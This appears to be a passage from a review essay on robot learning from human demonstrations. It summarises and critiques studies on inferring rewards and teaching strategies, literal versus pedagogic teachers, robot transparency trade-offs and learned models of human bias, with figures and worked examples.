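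*Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) tackled the first half of that problem with real people. One of its simulated robots delivers packages, and the penalty for crossing mud equals the penalty for three moves. The robot will make a two-move detour around mud but not a four-move one, and people have to work out this trade-off from examples. The teaching program estimates what a learner believes with a particle filter, a large set of guesses at the robot's reward weights whose probabilities it updates as evidence arrives. After a demonstration, the program lowers the probability of guesses that conflict with what was shown. When the learner predicts the robot's path wrongly in a test, the program raises the probability of guesses that fit the mistake, then picks another example to correct it.

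The researchers compared this responsive teaching with a fixed series of demonstrations, using 68 people in each group and the same median number of demonstrations and tests. Afterwards, participants predicted the robot's path in new situations. Those taught responsively lost 43% less reward through their mistakes (0.24 against 0.42, p = 0.027), mostly because they did better on the harder of two tasks, but they did not rate their own understanding significantly higher (p = 0.41). This is a concern for a robot that relies on people to report what they have learned, although a general rating of understanding is less precise than a stated probability.

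This study does not show that the belief model caused the gain, because the responsive version also added feedback, extra demonstrations and repeated tests. The program also treated everyone as learning from a demonstration in the same way. It adapted to what each person had understood, whereas the Learn robot adapts to how each person interprets what they see. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) uses the same kind of filter and distinguishes what the learner is expected to have learned from a demonstration from what they have shown they know in a test. Its method still teaches everyone from a fixed curriculum.

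### How people predict a robot

The learning strategies in the 2019 paper also assume that a person has a probability in mind for each possible movement. Parekh, Bramblett and colleagues (2024) proposed instead that people recognise a general pattern, such as "merging" or "staying in lane", and derive a rough prediction from it. Their paper, *Using High-Level Patterns to Estimate How Humans Predict a Robot will Behave*, came from Losey's group at Virginia Tech and the University of Virginia. Their neural network has to sort each interaction into one of a few categories before it predicts the robot's next actions. These predictions are meant to match people's expectations, since the robot's own actions are already planned.

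They tested the network with 22 people, who watched short clips of a driving task and an obstacle course and predicted the robot's next three actions from several starting positions. The network's predictions were significantly closer to the participants' than those of a similar network without discrete categories (p < 0.01). A second test used recordings of real traffic. These contain only the cars' paths, so the test shows that the network can forecast a car's motion but gives little evidence about what other drivers expected.

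If people do predict this coarsely, some may not notice the difference between slight and full exaggeration, which would limit what the Learn robot could do. The network doesn't replace the Learn robot, because it makes the same prediction for anyone who has seen the same movement, and Parekh and colleagues left using such predictions to choose the robot's actions for future work.

### Signals other than movement

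Much of the group's work since 2019 concerns how a robot that is still learning can show its teacher how much it has learned. Losey describes inflatable bags wrapped around a robot arm, which a person feels while guiding it. The robot trains several control programs on the same lessons. When the programs give different next actions, it inflates the bags to show that it is unsure. Other robots communicate through their movements or questions. A robot unsure how high to carry something might ask the person to choose between two paths of very different heights.

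The group can also personalise such signals without asking people what they believe. The robot adjusts its signals so that the person's actions depend as much as possible on what the robot has learned. If someone teaches differently when the robot is confused about grasping than when it is confused about placing, they have probably understood the signal. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) found that researchers measure a person's understanding of the robot with both objective measures and questionnaires, but it describes communicating a robot's learning to its teacher as an unsolved challenge.

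### When communication is not worth its cost

In the 2019 simulation, the robot's only aim is to raise the person's confidence in the goal, so exaggeration carries no penalty. A real arm that swings wide takes longer to reach the plate. Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023), in *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?*, accounted for such drawbacks by modelling a person and a robot who share a task and its reward. The robot is either capable or "confused", meaning limited in what it can do, and the person doesn't know which. In simulations, the best robot was more likely to hide its type when the interaction was short or the person learned slowly. In both cases, the team has little time to benefit from what the person finds out.

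They then tested this on 43 people. Thirty shared control of a simulated car online for three steps at a time, and earned significantly more reward overall with a robot that hid its type. The other 13 built block towers with a robot arm. These participants identified the arm's type correctly 75% of the time when it tried to reveal it and 48% when it did not, about the rate expected from guessing. They still scored higher with the robot that hid its type (p < 0.001). Neither group clearly preferred one robot to the other.

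The scoring of the tower task helps explain this. The team gained 0.5 points when person and robot chose the same block and lost 0.5 when they did not, while a taller block added only 0.1. The robot that hid its type was easier to match because it chose the same blocks whether it was capable or not. Knowing the robot's type gained people little by comparison. The study shows that a robot can communicate successfully and still make the team worse off, but the result could differ in a task where the robot's full abilities added more to the score.

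*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, including Losey, 2026) covers a driver who may use what they learn against the robot. A robot car has to merge in front of the same driver repeatedly. If the driver becomes sure that the robot will give way, they stop letting it in. The robot therefore tracks the driver's belief about how assertive it is, which changes slowly, and how the driver balances safety against progress, which changes faster. It infers both from how the person drives and how the two cars have moved around each other, so the driver never has to report a belief.

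Thirty people drove against three versions of the car in a simulator, with 20 merges for each. One version was always transparent and accommodating, one tried to stay unpredictable, and one switched between the two. Drivers increasingly exploited the transparent car, but they trusted it most, with a median rating of 5 out of 7 compared with 2 for the unpredictable car. The switching version kept drivers from pushing ahead about as well as the unpredictable one and had a median trust rating of 3.

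Mun and colleagues report low error in their estimates of the drivers' beliefs, but nobody knows what the drivers really believed. The researchers calculated the reference values afterwards from the recorded driving, using many of the same assumptions as the robot's model, so the low error shows that two related calculations agree. To check either calculation, the researchers would need separate evidence of what the drivers expected, such as their predictions of the car's next move.

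## Inferring rewards and teaching methods from gridworld demonstrations

The screw and plate simulations each gave the robot two strategies to choose between. In their largest test, Losey and O'Malley let the teaching strategy take any value on a scale, and the robot had to estimate it together with a set of reward weights. The task takes place on an 8-by-8 grid. Each square has a random selection of features from a list of 4, 8 or 16, and its reward is the sum of those features' weights. The person knows the weights and teaches them by marking every square with an arrow (up, down, left or right) that shows where to move next. This is an inverse reinforcement learning problem, because the robot has to work out the weights from these 64 arrows.

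An optimal teacher would draw the arrows that earn the most total reward, with each step of delay reducing a reward by 10%. The simulated teachers instead follow equation 25 of the paper:

$$\pi(u \mid x, \theta^*, \phi^*) \propto \exp\{\alpha\,[\,Q(x,u,\theta^*) + \phi^*\,(R(x',\theta^*) - R(x,\theta^*))\,]\}$$

Here $x'$ is the square the arrow points to, and α again sets how close to optimal the person's actions are. The new term represents a consistent habit. A teacher with a positive φ* leans towards neighbouring squares with high rewards, and one with a negative φ* leans towards those with low rewards. When φ* is zero, the formula describes the usual noisily optimal human.

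$Q$ already includes the next square's reward, discounted to 0.9 of its value, so φ* changes how much weight that reward gets. When φ* is +1, the teacher gives the reward about twice its proper weight, and when φ* is −1, the teacher gives it almost no weight.

Suppose α is 5 and a teacher is choosing between two arrows. Arrow A has a long-run value of 5.0 but leads to a square whose reward is 0.5 lower than the current square's. Arrow B has a long-run value of 4.8 and leads to a square whose reward is 0.5 higher.

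| φ* | Score of A | Score of B | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5.5 | 4.3 | 99.8% |
| 0 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 73% |
| +1 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 2% |

A robot that assumes a φ of +1 would consider arrow A very unlikely. On seeing it, the robot would shift its estimate towards weights that make A much more attractive, even if the teacher was only picking the better move.

### How well the robots did

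Losey and O'Malley used α values of 5, 10 and 20. For each combination of α and number of features, they simulated 100 teachers with φ* spread evenly between −1 and +1. Each teacher had a new grid and new weights. They compared the ideal robot with the Joint robot and two fixed-strategy robots, one assuming φ = −1 and the other φ = +1.

Losey and O'Malley measured reward error, strategy error and policy loss. Reward error is the sum of the differences between the estimated and true weights, and strategy error is the difference between the estimated and true φ. Policy loss, which matters most to a user, is the reward the robot loses by acting on its estimated weights instead of the true ones.

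The Joint robot had significantly lower policy loss than both fixed-strategy robots in all nine conditions. It also had significantly lower reward error in every comparison but one. With 16 features and an α of 5, its reward error did not differ significantly from that of the robot that assumed +1 (p = .498). In that condition, the robots had the most weights to estimate and the most erratic teachers to learn from.

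More consistent teachers made φ harder to estimate. Strategy error was significantly higher at an α of 20 than at 5 or 10, because the robot could not tell apart teachers whose φ* was above zero. In the two-arrow example above, at an α of 5, a teacher with a φ* of 0.5 chooses B 82% of the time and one with a φ* of 1 chooses it 98% of the time. At an α of 20, both choose it more than 99% of the time, so the robot can infer from the arrows which move scored higher but not by how much.

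Teachers with a negative φ* were easier to distinguish. Changing φ* from 0 to −1 removes nearly all the weight on the next square's reward, which probably changes more of the arrows than roughly doubling that weight by going from 0 to +1. Confusing two positive values does little harm if both teachers would have drawn the same arrows for the same rewards. This would also explain why the robot that assumed +1 estimated rewards better than the one that assumed −1, since it would have interpreted a wider range of teachers correctly.

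### Random arrows and missing comparisons

In a follow-up with 8 features and an α of 10, Losey and O'Malley replaced a growing share of the arrows with completely random ones, which equation 25 does not allow for. The Joint robot's strategy error rose in proportion to the noise, but its policy loss stayed close to the ideal robot's and significantly below that of both fixed-strategy robots.

Losey and O'Malley take this as evidence that the method tolerates people who fit none of its strategies. But random arrows are a mild misfit, because their effects partly cancel out, unlike those of a consistent habit. The "ideal" robot was also imperfect here, since it knew φ* but didn't know that some arrows were random.

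A bigger gap in the study is its choice of comparison robots. The fixed-strategy robots assumed the two most extreme values of φ, so each was wrong by an average of 1 on a 2-unit scale. Losey and O'Malley did not include a robot that assumed a φ of 0, which is the standard assumption in inverse reinforcement learning and would have been wrong by an average of 0.5. They also left out the Prior robot, which had been the strongest rival in the screw task when its starting odds were right. The Joint robot would probably have beaten both, since the teachers followed its own formula, but perhaps by much less.

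No real people took part, so the simulation can't show whether anyone's teaching varies along the scale that φ describes.

### People who teach and people who just do the task

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) used real demonstrations to study a robot that misjudges whether a person is trying to teach it. A literal person does the task as well as they can, with some noise. A pedagogic person chooses actions partly for what the robot will learn from them. Suppose a robot needs to know whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person walks on the grass to show the robot that it is allowed. A literal robot assumes people are literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes they are pedagogic.

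Milli and Dragan proved a ranking of the four pairings. Write $U(H,R)$ for the payoff that person $H$ and robot $R$ share, such as the accuracy of the robot's inference, with subscripts for literal and pedagogic:

$$U(H_P,R_P) \ge U(H_P,R_L) \ge U(H_L,R_L) \ge U(H_L,R_P)$$

In the proof, the first inequality holds because the pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic person. The second holds because a pedagogic person, also by definition, helps a literal robot at least as much as a literal person does. The third holds because the literal robot is the best partner for a literal person. It is therefore safer for a robot to mistake a pedagogic person for a literal one than the reverse.

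The demonstrations came from *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016). Sixty people moved through a grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal. Each of three colours was either safe or lost the player two points, so there were eight possible reward functions. One group only had to score points. The second group knew that another person would watch their moves and then play on a different grid, and that they would earn that person's points too. The second group took detours to visit different safe colours and often looped back over them, revisiting squares 1.38 times on average compared with 0.10 for the first group. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm learned the rewards better from the second group's demonstrations, as the ranking's second inequality would suggest.

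When Milli and Dragan ran their robots on these data, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with pedagogic people. The literal robot also did slightly better with pedagogic people, which contradicts the first inequality, but that difference was not significant.

Part of the explanation is that people given the same instructions behaved differently. The literal model fit 89.7% of the people who were only doing the task better than the pedagogic model did, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those asked to teach. In simulations where 30% of the teachers acted literally, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still the more accurate of the two, so the real teachers must have differed from the pedagogic model in other ways.

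### A better model of people that did not help

Milli and Dragan then tried a mixed model, in which the person follows the pedagogic rule with some probability at each move and the literal rule otherwise. With that probability set to 0.5, the model predicted the teachers' moves far better than either pure model, but a robot that used it inferred the rewards no more accurately.

According to the paper's detailed results, Milli and Dragan's mixed robot used the same probability for everyone, so it works like the Prior robot, not the Joint robot. The introduction, however, describes it as estimating how pedagogic each person is, which would make it a direct test of Losey and O'Malley's idea. Milli and Dragan estimated a separate value for each person only to simulate demonstrations. These values fell roughly into two clusters, so learning them might have helped, but the study did not test that.

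They also prove, more generally, that a model can predict people's actions better and still be worse at inferring their goals. Their proof uses nine observations, with two possible goals and three possible actions.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices made by people with goal 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Choices made by people with goal 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Accurate model's probabilities for goal 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
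| Skewed model's probabilities for goal 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

For goal 1, both models give the three actions probabilities of 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The nine choices are four times as probable under the accurate model as under the skewed model. But actions 1 and 3 reveal the goal under either model, so only the three uses of action 2 test the inference.

Given action 2, the accurate model assigns each goal a probability of 1/2, so the joint probability of the three correct answers is (1/2)³, or 0.125. The skewed model assigns goal 2 a probability of 2/3, so the joint probability is (1/3)(2/3)², or 0.148. The published proof mistakenly has (2/3)³ in place of (2/3)², which would lower the result to 0.099 and reverse the conclusion.

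However, the example depends on a second error. Both models start with even odds on the two goals, although goal 2 is twice as common in the data, and the skewed model's mistake happens to offset this. If the starting odds matched the data, the accurate model would score 0.148 and the skewed one 0.128. Correcting one wrong assumption can therefore make inference worse if another remains. A robot like Joint, which learns the person's strategy but assumes much else, could have the same problem.

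Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, argue that literal robots have a serious weakness of their own. In their example, a person and a robot each add one block to finish a structure. One possible shape needs both blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. Someone who wants the first shape must put their block at the side, but someone who wants the second would do so half the time. Seeing a block at the side therefore only doubles a literal robot's odds on the first shape. If the robot initially gave the first shape a probability below one third, it will build the other one whatever the person does.

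A pedagogic robot expects anyone who wants the second shape to put their block on top to avoid confusion, so it immediately infers from a block on the side that the person wants the first shape. This works if people reason that way. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac checked it by calculation, without human participants.

### Adding strategies or learning them from data

Losey and O'Malley acknowledge that a real person may match none of the robot's strategies, which they say is often unavoidable. They suggest that designers use data from earlier trials to build a richer set of strategies that includes the person's.

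The drawback of a richer set is that it gives the robot more ways to explain the same behaviour. A person who keeps turning left may want what is there, or may want to avoid it and be very bad at doing so. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) cites a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that, for any reward function, some way of planning would produce exactly what the person did, so behaviour alone cannot settle such questions. The gridworld study largely avoids this problem by limiting φ to a narrow range around optimal behaviour.

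Shah and colleagues tried to learn how people plan without listing the possibilities. They trained a neural network to imitate a demonstrator's planning and then used it to infer rewards. To get around the proof, they assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the robot knows the rewards for some of those tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

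They tested this on 12 simulated demonstrators, including short-sighted and overconfident ones. A robot acting on the inferred rewards earned 89.5% of the possible reward on average when it knew some rewards beforehand, and 86.4% when it did not. A robot using the same kind of network earned 79.7% when it assumed people were noisily optimal, and 67.0% when it assumed they were perfectly optimal.

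The network itself introduced error. For an optimal demonstrator, an exact planning program recovered 98.1% of the reward, compared with about 87% for the learned planner. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning people's biases. Their full results are more mixed. The exact program did better for all six demonstrators who acted without random noise, but it earned less than 9% of the reward for two of the noisy ones and averaged only 71.9% overall.

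Simulations by Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, are more encouraging for Losey and O'Malley's approach. Treating a systematically biased person as noisy could be worse than ignoring their behaviour. But a robot that assumed the right type of bias did better than one that assumed noise, even if it misjudged the bias's strength. An approximate list of strategies may therefore be good enough, provided it covers the kinds of bias people have.

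Chan and colleagues also found that a person's bias can make their preferences easier to infer if the robot models the bias correctly. In one of their driving examples, a rational driver behaves the same way whatever speed they prefer, but a short-sighted driver starts to overtake if they like to go fast.

*Supervised Reward Inference*, a 2025 paper by Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, makes the most use of past data. It trains a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, with no model of the person. The network came close to the maximum score for every type of demonstrator in Shah and colleagues' test. In a simulated task where a robot arm had to pick up an object and place it at a goal, the network learned from gestures that only reached towards the goal. The resulting robot scored 0.82, where 1 means reaching the goal exactly, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true rewards.

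The gestures were computer-generated, and the main experiments used 1,280 training tasks with known rewards. The method also requires new users to behave like the people in the training data. A designer who followed Losey and O'Malley's suggestion would face a similar limit, since earlier trials can reveal only earlier users' strategies.

### What recent work assumes about the teacher

Some researchers now assume less about how people go wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) covers several imperfect teachers and assumes only that each falls short of optimal by no more than a stated amount. The method keeps every reward function under which all the teachers stay within their limits. The designer must specify how large people's mistakes can be, but not what kind they are. However, the robot gets a set of possible reward functions without probabilities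 to rank them.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, drop the assumption that the person's behaviour is stable. Their example is a viewer who is still finding out which films they like. They point out that earlier methods for learning from imperfect people treat the person's way of acting as fixed. Losey and O'Malley do the same by treating φ* as constant.

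They prove that what the robot can learn depends on how the person improves. If the robot knows only that the person's average loss shrinks towards zero, it can learn which action is best, but there is no general guarantee that it can learn how much better that action is. If the person gradually becomes noisily optimal, and the robot knows how noisy, it can estimate the rewards from how often the person chooses each action. The teachers with an α of 20 also made it hard to learn how much better one move was than another, because they almost never picked the lower-scoring move.

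Milli and Dragan suggested another option, which is to help people become more pedagogic instead of building robots that expect it. *Training People to Reward Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2025) used machine teaching to guide novices as they learned to demonstrate a movement skill, with only eight demonstrations. The guidance improved the robot's learning by 89% on the skill the novices practised and by 70% on skills they had not seen during training.
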